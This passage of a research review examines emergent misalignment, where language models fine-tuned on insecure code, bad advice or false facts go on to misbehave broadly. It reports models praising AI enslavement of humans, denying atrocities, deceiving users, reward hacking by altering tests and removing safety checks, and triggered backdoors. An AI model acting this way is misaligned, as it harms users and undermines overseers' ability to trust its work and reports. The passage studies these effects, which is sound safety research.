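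Betley, Warncke and colleagues first made the effect public in February 2025, and they describe how they found it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They adapted 6,000 coding tasks from *Sleeper Agents* and removed every mention of security. Each task came with a code-only answer that contained a security flaw but no comment warning the user about it. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples.

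The model learned to write insecure code and did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also sometimes answered harmless questions unrelated to code by asserting that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving plainly illegal advice. On eight test questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, but the rate rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

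Broad misalignment can also arise without training on code. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers, using continuations from a model they had told to be evil. These often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The training data left out the instruction to be evil, but the fine-tuned models still gave misaligned answers, especially to questions in the same format as the training data. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

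Turner and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in this work, models with as few as 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent. Many later studies used the same three datasets.

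### How a judge model scores the answers

Researchers ask the fine-tuned model each test question many times. A typical question asks what it would do as ruler of the world. This produces thousands of answers, too many to grade easily by hand, so researchers usually have another language model grade them. The judge model reads each question and answer and gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment (how well the answer fits human values) and one for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

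The coherence score is meant to exclude rambling and broken text, not factual errors. The judge instructions in *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which follow earlier studies, allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 for coherence. A model that had forgotten some medical knowledge and confidently recommended a dangerous dose could therefore count as misaligned, even if it had no tendency to do harm.

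In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report rates for three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, which they fine-tuned on Turner and colleagues' three datasets. They required a coherence score of at least 70. They tested the copies on 168 prompts about subjects not covered by the training data, and later on nine prompts from a separate set.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, 168 prompts with 8 answers each | Misaligned answers, 9 prompts with 16 answers each |
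|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 26.8% | 38.9% |
| Risky financial advice | 34.5% | 50.7% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 27.3% | 41.7% |

### Why the rates differ between studies

The same three models scored 12 to 16 points higher on the nine prompts, so the choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of training data. Part of the reason may be that the nine prompts came from a set in which the medical model had already given each prompt both a good answer and a misaligned one, so all nine could draw out a misaligned answer.

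Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the questions directly in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*. They fine-tuned a separate model on bad answers for each of twelve combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. Prompts also differed in how much room they left for an answer that was both coherent and harmful. A question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. A study that trains on bad advice and tests with requests for advice should therefore find a high rate of misalignment.

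The measured rate of misaligned answers also depends on the scoring rule and the judge. Gupta and colleagues re-scored existing answers from a model trained on legal data. The rate was 26.87% if an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as acceptable and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned. When they instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, the rate was 32.71% under either rule. For another set of answers, changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02%.

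Studies also calculate misalignment rates from different totals. Haseeb and Tahir count misaligned answers as a share of all answers, while Gupta and colleagues count them as a share of the coherent ones. On the nine prompts, the medical model gave 144 answers, of which 109 were coherent and 56 were misaligned. That is 38.9% by the first method and 51.4% by the second, so readers can't compare the two studies' percentages directly.

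Ordinary training data can dilute the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama 3.3 70B model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at 18%. Wang and colleagues found that the proportion of bad data needed depends on the subject. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only when 75% of the code answers were insecure.

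Low rates are especially hard to interpret, because harmless training can produce them. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music. Afterwards, 5.88% of its coherent answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. The figure was 4.52% after training on 200 factual answers about subjects such as manure and stool samples. An earlier study had found 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. A rate of a few per cent could therefore come from almost any unusual dataset, but the rates of 25% or more in Haseeb and Tahir's models are harder to explain this way.

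### Twins trained on good answers

Researchers compare the misaligned model with similarly fine-tuned models to find out what in the training data causes the effect. Betley and colleagues trained one such model on the same kind of coding tasks, but with secure answers, and it did not become broadly misaligned. So fine-tuning a model only on code was not enough to cause the effect.

Betley and colleagues trained another twin on the same insecure code, but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to use in teaching. This model did not show similar misalignment either. This is the most informative comparison here because both models had the same opportunity to learn about security flaws, but the assistant's role in the examples differed. Supplying flawed code to a teacher who asks for it is helpful, while slipping it to a user who wanted working software is harmful.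 Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples matters, as well as the content of those examples.

In terms of the decision formula, the code in the two datasets carried the same information about P, the likely results of running it, but the examples implied different values of U. We would expect this if the training had changed the model's disposition, but it isn't proof, because the prompts also gave the models different information about when people want insecure code.

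Bad advice is a messier case because it teaches false statements along with bad conduct. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Their stricter definition of misalignment required malicious intent or the promotion of something illegal or unethical, so a wish for more power did not count. Only the wrong answers produced misalignment, and they did so in every subject. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, perhaps partly because models trained on the obviously wrong answers tended to give satirical replies, which the grader treated as incoherent.

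The models trained on correct and incorrect answers may differ in what they believe about health or cars, so this comparison doesn't separate knowledge from disposition as clearly as the one with requested code. But after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. False beliefs about cars can't explain that answer, because they don't make robbery a sensible way to earn money. If a change in belief explains it, the change must extend well beyond cars, and showing that would require separate tests of what the model treats as true.

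Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it became increasingly misaligned. The reward was only a number, so the model wasn't copying false claims from a dataset. The researchers think this makes it more likely that training drew on something the model already represented, and they trace the effect to internal features that resemble a malicious persona.

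Betley and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, much like the one Lermen and colleagues produced. It complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned. By contrast, the models trained on insecure code typically refused explicit requests for harm but gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Someone who saw such a model refuse to help with a crime might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that its advice on other subjects was safe.

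Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to be misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. As with a sleeper agent, researchers can compare how the same weights behave with and without the trigger.

### When the good answers are also longer

A twin is a fair control only if the quality of the answers is the only important difference in its training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that this condition can easily fail. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. In their initial results, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed.

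The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. The apparent lasting change in the model's values seems to have depended heavily on the length of the answers.

This is a serious warning about experiments on recovery, but a weaker objection to emergent misalignment itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Other studies have also found that recovery is easy. Wang and colleagues gave a model trained on insecure code 35 steps of training on correct health advice, after which only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. Askin and colleagues restored alignment with good answers from almost any of their twelve combinations of subject and task. If these results hold when the answers match in length, they will be evidence against the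 idea that the models had lost their knowledge, because a few health answers could hardly restore forgotten facts about many other subjects.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

Developers are unlikely to train a commercial model on thousands of deliberately bad answers, but they may well reward bad behaviour by accident. This happens in reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward in training without doing the task properly, for example by altering the tests meant to check its program.

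Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, both trained on the same range of programming tasks. One copy was trained with a weak grader that missed changes to the tests, and by the end of training this copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other was trained with a stricter grader and hardly ever tried to cheat. Neither copy gave any misaligned answers on the main set of questions. But the copy that cheated was more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and more likely to remove safety checks that conflicted with its task. GPT-4o showed both changes after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of cheating, and it also invented more answers about events too recent for it to know.

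The two o3-mini copies had seen the same tasks, but one had also learned from experience which tricks fooled the grader, so their knowledge differed. A better test would give both models the same information about the tricks.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to comparing models with the same knowledge. Misalignment rose only in training runs where the model learned to reward hack. Models trained with inoculation prompts, which present the cheating as acceptable, scored about as low for misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. Two models can therefore both learn to exploit a grader and still behave differently elsewhere, depending on how the training prompts described the exploit. The comparison would be stronger if a direct test showed that both models knew the same tricks equally well.

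The same study then tested whether a belief could give this protection, by training a model on invented documents which taught that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The trained model asserted this much more often than the original, even in debates and under adversarial prompts, and judged its own cheating more favourably. But the documents did not inoculate it against emergent misalignment. Anyone who had measured the belief and expected it to work like the prompt would have predicted wrongly. A defender of belief-based prediction could reply that the belief was too shallow to count, as the paper's title suggests, but the belief passed tests much like those of Slocum and colleagues.

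*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, including work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in a developer's production training. Askin and colleagues cite a finding that models trained on production data are still misaligned when episodes of reward hacking are removed from that data. If so, a model can pick up the misalignment without reading examples of the hacks, and the misalignment does not spread through knowledge of particular tricks.

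### Different behaviour behind the same rate

A single rate combines very different kinds of bad answer. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about gaining control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure such differences. Its 3,202 test items cover eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each model, it leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is only doing what it was trained to do when it gives more.

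For each behaviour, the benchmark compares the model before and after fine-tuning:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before).

Here r is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and Δ is the increase in r after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model was deceptive in 60% of its answers before and 77% afterwards, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. A model that went from 0% to 43% would have the same score, so the original rates matter when reading the results. For deception, the original rates were already between 46% and 70%.

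Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets. They also made control versions of twelve datasets, with the same prompts but good answers, and models trained on these scored close to zero for bad behaviour. This agrees with the earlier controls and suggests that the test prompts alone did not cause the bad behaviour.

They then asked the fine-tuned models Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The resulting rates had a correlation of 0.84 with the overall size of the change, but were a much weaker guide to which behaviours changed. In 68% of the 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the two differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced an average rate of zero on the eight questions but an average discrimination score of 0.18. A low rate on the standard questions is therefore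 poor evidence that fine-tuning left a model's behaviour unchanged.

### Lost capability

A fine-tuned model that has become less capable doesn't form a matched pair with the original, even if it also behaves worse, because its dangerous advice might come from lost knowledge rather than a changed disposition.

EMERGE checks for this with three tests that need no judge: science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. The table gives the average change over the thirteen datasets.

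| Model | Average misalignment score (Δ) | Change in capability, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Ministral had by far the highest misalignment score and also lost the most capability, and Domingues and colleagues accept that part of its score may reflect that loss. The problem is worst for behaviours such as hallucination, where the judge compares the answer with a known fact, so a model that has forgotten the fact will do badly. But lost capability can't explain the whole pattern, because Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much as Ministral and had less than half its misalignment score.

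Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B are better candidates for a matched pair, because their capability scores rose slightly while their behaviour became clearly worse. They still fall short of the minimum evidence. Only the science questions test much factual knowledge, and a loss on one dataset may not show in an average over thirteen. The share of coherent answers also fell by 13 to 27 points in these models, and EMERGE scores behaviour only on the coherent answers.

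Other checks of capability are limited. Gupta and colleagues note that Betley and colleagues' original study found little drop in scores on some standard benchmarks, but that few studies have tested a broader range of abilities. Haseeb and Tahir gave their models 30 elementary mathematics questions. The model trained on harmful medical advice got 22 right, and its counterpart trained on good medical advice got 25. Chance could easily account for a three-question gap on such a short quiz, and the quiz did not test medical knowledge.

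A longer quiz would not by itself show whether the models' beliefs had changed. Betley and colleagues found a marked difference between their insecure-code models and the controls on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often models repeat common human falsehoods. But a model would get the same score whether it now believed the falsehoods or merely stated them.

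## Whether emergent misalignment also changes what the model treats as true

A model can repeat a falsehood on TruthfulQA without believing it, so two groups of researchers used truth probes to check what misaligned models internally treat as true. Their results seem to conflict. Sturgeon and colleagues found that misaligned models treated some false claims as more true than before, especially claims that deny or excuse atrocities. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models to state a false fact and found that the most misaligned ones still treated the true version as true.

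### Models that play historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues first asked whether a model that speaks as someone else also adopts that person's beliefs. Ten of their 15 characters were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. All the statements are false today, so a difference in how the model treats the two sets should reflect the character's opinions.

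After simple fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B stayed in character in 98.4% of its answers about who it was. But it hardly took on the character's false beliefs, whose calibrated probe scores rose by only 0.05. When challenged, it defended those beliefs 14.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the falsehoods the character would have rejected.

In one conversation that Sturgeon and colleagues published, the model, speaking as Darwin, asserted that light travels through the aether. When challenged, it stayed in character but gave up the claim, replying that it was "no physicist" and should not have spoken with such certainty. Open Character Training had a deeper effect, producing models that denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

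### Neutral facts and charged claims

The researchers ran similar tests on three models that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice. On 24 open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 12.6% of the time, Qwen3-8B 10% and Llama 3.3 70B 6%. The original models gave none.

The test statements fell into 13 categories. Some were neutral facts, such as which country has Paris as its capital, on which a cruel character and a kind one would agree. Most were about morally loaded subjects, and their false versions were often charged claims, meaning claims that deny, excuse or recommend harm. They included the claims that the Holocaust was exaggerated, that Stalin was right to eliminate his enemies, and that AI systems should seize nuclear weapons when it benefits them. A charged claim can be a factual falsehood, a moral judgement or both.

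For each category, Sturgeon and colleagues calculated how much further towards "true" the false statements scored in the misaligned model than in the original.

| Subject of the false statements | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of historical atrocities | +0.41 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| Praise for people who committed atrocities | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Conspiracy theories | +0.18 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
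| AI dominance over humans | +0.03 | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Simple facts, such as capital cities | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Facts from an independent dataset | +0.11 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

In Llama, the two kinds of claim about historical evil rose by 0.28 on average, while the neutral facts barely moved. By this measure, Llama and its misaligned copy match on neutral facts but differ on claims about historical evil. The result is less clear in Qwen2.5-14B, where the neutral facts rose by about 0.1.

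These figures are changes, so they don't show where the statements ended up. A rise of 0.28 is a little over a quarter of the distance between the average false statement and the average true one. The misaligned model may still treat Holocaust denial as false, though less clearly than before.

The models had trained on medical advice, so they can't have picked up these claims by copying them. To check whether medical data was essential, Sturgeon and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code, which expresses no opinions about history. Only 1.3% of its answers were misaligned, yet denial of atrocities rose by 0.23. Claims in favour of AI dominance fell by 0.36. That fall makes it hard to explain the behaviour by a change in belief, because statements that AI should enslave humans were among the best-known symptoms of training on insecure code.

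Scores for claims about historical evil rose more with more training on harmful data. In Llama, they rose by 0.21 after 4,000 examples of bad medical advice and by 0.28 after 7,049. They rose by 0.51 in a model that was trained on three harmful datasets and gave misaligned answers 38% of the time. But in the most heavily trained models, scores for neutral facts rose too, so part of the increase was a general shift.

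### How strong the evidence for changed beliefs is

Training on bad advice rotated the truth direction considerably, with a cosine between the old and new directions of 0.58 in Llama and 0.35 in Qwen2.5-14B. Retraining the probe did not create the rise for denial of atrocities in Llama, because the old probe gave an even larger rise, 0.48 compared with 0.29 for the retrained one. However, the researchers also kept the original model's calibration for this check, so the 0.48 would include any rise shared by all statements.

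A more serious worry is that the probe may track plausibility instead of truth. If that fully explained the results, one might expect the probe's scores for claims about AI dominance to rise too, but in two of the three models they hardly rose or even fell. This is only indirect evidence that plausibility is not the whole explanation.

The figures of 0.28 for misalignment and 0.05 for character training are also hard to compare, because the researchers tested the two kinds of model on different statements. The characters' falsehoods already scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, so their scores had less room to rise. The original comparison also used unequal amounts of training, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace using 7,049 examples, as many as in the bad medical advice. Scores for her false beliefs rose by 0.17, while scores for claims about historical evil rose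 by 0.44 in the misaligned model. The gap remains, but the size of the effect is uncertain, because the same amount of bad advice produced a rise of only 0.28 in the main experiment.

The challenge test seems to provide independent support. The misaligned Llama defended 56% of the false claims that the researchers attributed to it and reasoned from 82% of them. The original models defended at most 3% in any category. In one published conversation, a misaligned model said that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities had done no harm, and repeated the claim when challenged.

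But the 56% is 218 out of 390 claims from all 13 categories, including the neutral ones. The misaligned models often defended false claims about neutral facts too, even though the probe scores for such claims had barely changed in Llama. In an appendix, Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the test measures general rigidity rather than something specific to misalignment.

The misaligned Llama defended true claims only 35% of the time, so ordinary stubbornness doesn't explain the result either. A change in some of its beliefs alone probably wouldn't make a model defend falsehoods more firmly than truths. Thousands of examples of confident bad advice may instead have taught the Llama to defend whatever false thing it had just said. That would be a change of disposition, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

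The probe and the challenge test also give different results for which claims the model believes. Across the 13 categories, the correlation between the rise in probe score and the rate of defence was about 0.47, which could be chance with so few categories. Within categories there was no relationship. The character models behaved more as one would expect of believers, defending about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average on the probe and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

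In their post about the study, Sturgeon and colleagues describe belief as having layers: saying something, defending it, reasoning from it and, at the deepest level, representing it internally as true. The results for neutral falsehoods suggest that training can change the upper layers without changing the deepest one. The 56% and the 0.28 are therefore better read as separate effects of the training than as signs of a single change in belief.

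### Training on answers of graded wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started from facts a model already knew. They asked it for wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, then had it rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and the researchers sorted them into five groups. For a question about where to go to see the Eiffel Tower, one answer in the least wrong group was Madrid, and one in the most wrong group said the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

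The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each group, as well as control copies on correct answers. Although the wrong answers contained nothing harmful, the copies trained on them became broadly misaligned. Among the copies trained on wrong mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% for the least wrong group to over 60% for the most wrong, with little loss of general capability. The 60% can't be compared with the 6% for Sturgeon and colleagues' Llama model, given what Domingues and colleagues say about comparing such rates.

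In all four subjects, misalignment rose with the original model's disbelief in the answers, as measured by its multiple-choice probabilities. The correlation was above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' original questions and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers measured this disbelief before fine-tuning, so a developer could in principle use it as an early warning.

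However, the answers the model disbelieved most were also the most absurd, so this experiment can't separate the effect of disbelief from that of absurdity. The pattern may not be universal either, since subtly wrong answers had the slightly larger effect in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

After the fine-tuning, the multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the true answer, but the truth probe was worse at identifying it the more wrong the training answers were. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement between a model's written answers, probabilities and probe scores "internal inconsistency", and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

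### Twelve single facts

Few developers would train a model on absurd trivia, but many need to update individual facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore changed one fact at a time. They began with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly treated as true, because training can't contradict a belief the model never had. The false versions included claims that Remain won the UK's 2016 referendum and Britain stayed in the EU, and that Germany's parliament rejected the bill to legalise recreational cannabis.

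For each fact, the researchers wrote 120 questions. Some asked about the fact directly, and others depended on it, such as a request from a Londoner to plan a weekend in Paris. They told a model to base its answers on the false version and never admit it was false. They then fine-tuned a model on the questions and answers without this instruction.

All 12 fine-tuned models asserted the false version, but they differed in their normalised margin, which the researchers call the surviving belief in the true fact. Misalignment rose with this surviving belief, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the AI Security Institute's.

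The 0.96 correlation seems to leave out the fact about Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would suggest. The sample is also small. If the twelve facts were chosen at random, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 would be about 0.35 to 0.93, so the relationship is probably real but may be much weaker than the headline figure.

Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the Brexit and cannabis-law models, whose MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the original model's. But the models trained on falsehoods scored five to eight points lower on following instructions than controls trained on the true version.

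Two of the study's results are in tension, and its general account doesn't resolve this. In the experiment with graded answers, the probe's scores favoured the truth least in the most misaligned models, but the opposite was true in the experiment with single facts. A developer who had used the graded experiment to treat scores that only weakly favoured the truth as a warning sign would have been reassured by the most misaligned single-fact models. Perhaps training on many wrong answers disrupted the pattern that the probe detects, while training on one false fact left it mostly intact, but the experiments don't settle this.

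### The same falsehood told as a story

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also taught each falsehood in a second way. They gave the model that wrote the training answers a description of a world in which the false version had happened, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. This replaced the instruction to be incorrect. They again removed the description before fine-tuning.

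The story version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. For the other, a fact about mitochondria, the two versions tied on the AI Security Institute's questions, but the story version did better on Betley and colleagues' questions. In most models trained on stories, the surviving belief fell below zero, meaning that the probe now scored the false version of the fact as more true. So models that had come to believe a falsehood tended to behave better than models that stated it without believing it.

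Checking the training data for harm would not have revealed the difference. A safety filter flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact dataset it screened, but over 75% of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice.

The two versions differed in wording, however. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell them apart 89.3% of the time, though only 59.6% of the time for a fact it hadn't seen. One set of answers came from a model told to deceive, and the other from a model told it was being truthful. Traces of the instruction to deceive may have passed on a deceptive character, much as the numbers from an "evil" model passed on misalignment in Betley and colleagues' experiment. A deceptive character knows the truth and hides it, so this could explain both the extra misalignment and the surviving belief. The differences among the 12 instructed datasets would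 be harder to explain this way, because they all began with the same kind of instruction.

### Whether the two studies conflict

In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, more misaligned models treated charged falsehoods as closer to true, but in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' single-fact experiments, more misaligned models kept a stronger preference for the truth. Both results can be right because they concern different statements. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test the false medical claims their models had learned to make, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test claims about atrocities. The same model could treat it as true that Britain left the EU, say that Britain stayed, and also treat praise for Stalin as closer to true than it did before.

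The sizes of the effects can't be compared either, because the two studies put their probe scores on different scales.

One explanation might cover both results. Training on bad answers may move a model towards a malicious or dishonest character. Such a character would still know ordinary facts, including the ones it lies about, but would see dictators and their victims differently. This is speculation, and it fits poorly with the fall in support for AI dominance after training on insecure code.

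Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, looked for conflicts between what a misaligned model believes and what it says. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on good or bad answers about code, mathematics and medicine. They then used MASK, a benchmark that records a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief and checks whether the model contradicts that belief when given a reason to lie. In one case, a misaligned model that believed investigators had found harmful substances in a product told customers that the product was healthy.

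MASK measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its own neutral answers. On one part of the benchmark, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. Another part gave the opposite result for mathematics, but most comparisons showed less honesty after training on bad answers. So narrow fine-tuning can make a model more likely to contradict its own neutral answers, which is a change in disposition. The benchmark can't show whether fine-tuning also changed those neutral answers, because it doesn't compare them with the original model's.

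Hu and colleagues give another reason to doubt that worse data always has a worse effect. On a second benchmark, which counts how often a model deceives, models trained on subtly insecure code deceived in 31.6% of cases, and models trained on severely insecure code in 26.8%. For mathematics and medicine, the severe errors did more harm than the subtle ones.

### Combining belief with what training taught the model to say

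The single-fact models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on the true version strongly believe the truth and show hardly any misalignment. Among the models trained on the false version, those that strongly believe the truth are the most misaligned. A strong belief in the truth therefore predicts either low or high misalignment, depending on what the model learned to assert.

A simple formula captures this. Let m be the surviving belief in the true version, and let A be 1 if training taught the model to assert the false version and 0 if it taught the true one. Then, roughly,

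misalignment rate = r₀ + A × (c + k × m).

Here r₀ is the rate in a model trained on the truth, c is the extra misalignment when the probe favours neither version, and k is how much each unit of surviving belief adds. The formula only summarises the pattern and would hold at most over the range the researchers tested.

Suppose, for illustration, that r₀ is 1%, c is 10 percentage points and k is 8 percentage points. A model with m = 3 would give misaligned answers 35% of the time if it had learned to assert the falsehood, and 1% of the time if it had learned to assert the truth. If a model had come to believe the falsehood it asserts, so that m = −1, it would give misaligned answers 3% of the time.

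Someone who could read only the models' beliefs about this fact could not tell the 35% model from the 1% model. The belief is useful only to someone who also knows A. This supports the weak claim, with the trained assertion replacing the model's aims from earlier examples. Developers may find this version easier to apply, because they usually know what they trained a model to say but cannot directly measure its aims.

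Knowing both m and A isn't enough for a precise prediction. In the models trained on stories, misalignment rose more slowly with surviving belief, so k depends on how the training data presents the falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues accept that surviving belief alone doesn't determine the rate. The correlations also describe models they had already tested, and predicting the rate for a new fact would be a harder test.

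### Cause and order

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a conflict between what a model believes and what it learned to say may cause the misalignment. Alternatively, blatantly false answers may push the model towards a dishonest character, with the surviving belief as a by-product. Cause and effect are just as unclear for charged claims. A model might start to act badly because it has come to see atrocities as more acceptable, or that change in view might result from learning to act badly. Measurements taken after training can't distinguish these possibilities.

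Studies that followed models during training show that a model can learn to produce bad answers before it becomes broadly misaligned, but they don't show when its beliefs change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests on models saved after every five steps of training on insecure code. On average, the models had acquired 93% of the new skill before any broad misalignment appeared. In training curves from Wang and colleagues, insecure code also became more common slightly before other bad behaviour did. Rao and colleagues found that internal changes during training went back and forth and didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

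A better experiment would vary belief and assertion separately. Researchers would start with two versions of a model, one that believes Britain left the EU and one that believes it stayed. They would then train one copy of each version on true answers and another on false answers, using the same text for both versions.

| Belief before training | Trained to say that Britain left | Trained to say that Britain stayed |
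|---|---|---|
| Britain left | True answers that the model believes | False answers that the model disbelieves |
| Britain stayed | True answers that the model disbelieves | False answers that the model believes |

If the conflict between belief and assertion causes misalignment, both models trained on answers they disbelieve should become misaligned, including the one trained on true answers. If false answers are enough, both models trained on them (the right-hand column) should become misaligned. Because the two rows use the same answers, traces of a deceptive instruction in the text could not explain a difference between the rows.

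It is difficult to give a model a false belief without changing much else. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) offer a possible method in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in a special tag at the start of the prompt, to try to make the model believe any new fact in the tag. On simple questions, the model trained on 10,000 facts acted on new ones without citing the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model.

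They also checked whether the trained model internally represented the false facts as false. They translated each model's internal activity into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but not when the trained model did. Their training method also did less damage to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones than training a separate model on each false fact.

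One set of weights could then start the experiment with either belief, depending on the tag. But Sutradhar and Roger found that these beliefs were easier to dislodge by challenging them than beliefs implanted by training on a single fact. Training the model to contradict such a belief might erase it. Researchers would therefore need to save copies of the model every few training steps and test each one for its belief about the EU, its scores on charged claims and its rate of misaligned answers.

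If the scores on charged claims rose only after the misaligned answers began, the change in belief could not have started the bad behaviour. If the scores rose first, the change in belief might have started it, but something else in the training could still have caused both. Researchers could then repeat the training while holding the scores on charged claims at their original level. If misalignment still appeared, that change in belief would not be necessary for it.

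## Whether beliefs about itself or about right and wrong would have predicted the behaviour

Neutral factual questions leave out other beliefs besides those about atrocities. An altered model might also have come to believe that it is a harmful system, that harming users is good, or that the assistant whose lines it writes is a villain. A defender of the strong claim can reply that the altered models never shared all their originals' beliefs, and that a complete record of their beliefs would have predicted what they did.

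Like interpretationism, the reply risks being circular. Unless someone measures the extra belief before seeing the behaviour, saying that the model "believes that it should write exploitable code" only restates that it writes exploitable code.

### What misaligned models report about themselves

Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe its own learned behaviour without seeing examples of it. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested this ability in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned each size on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then tried to reverse the effects by fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they asked the model to rate itself on six scales, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest.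 One of the four ways of asking was indirect. The model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each representing a trait.

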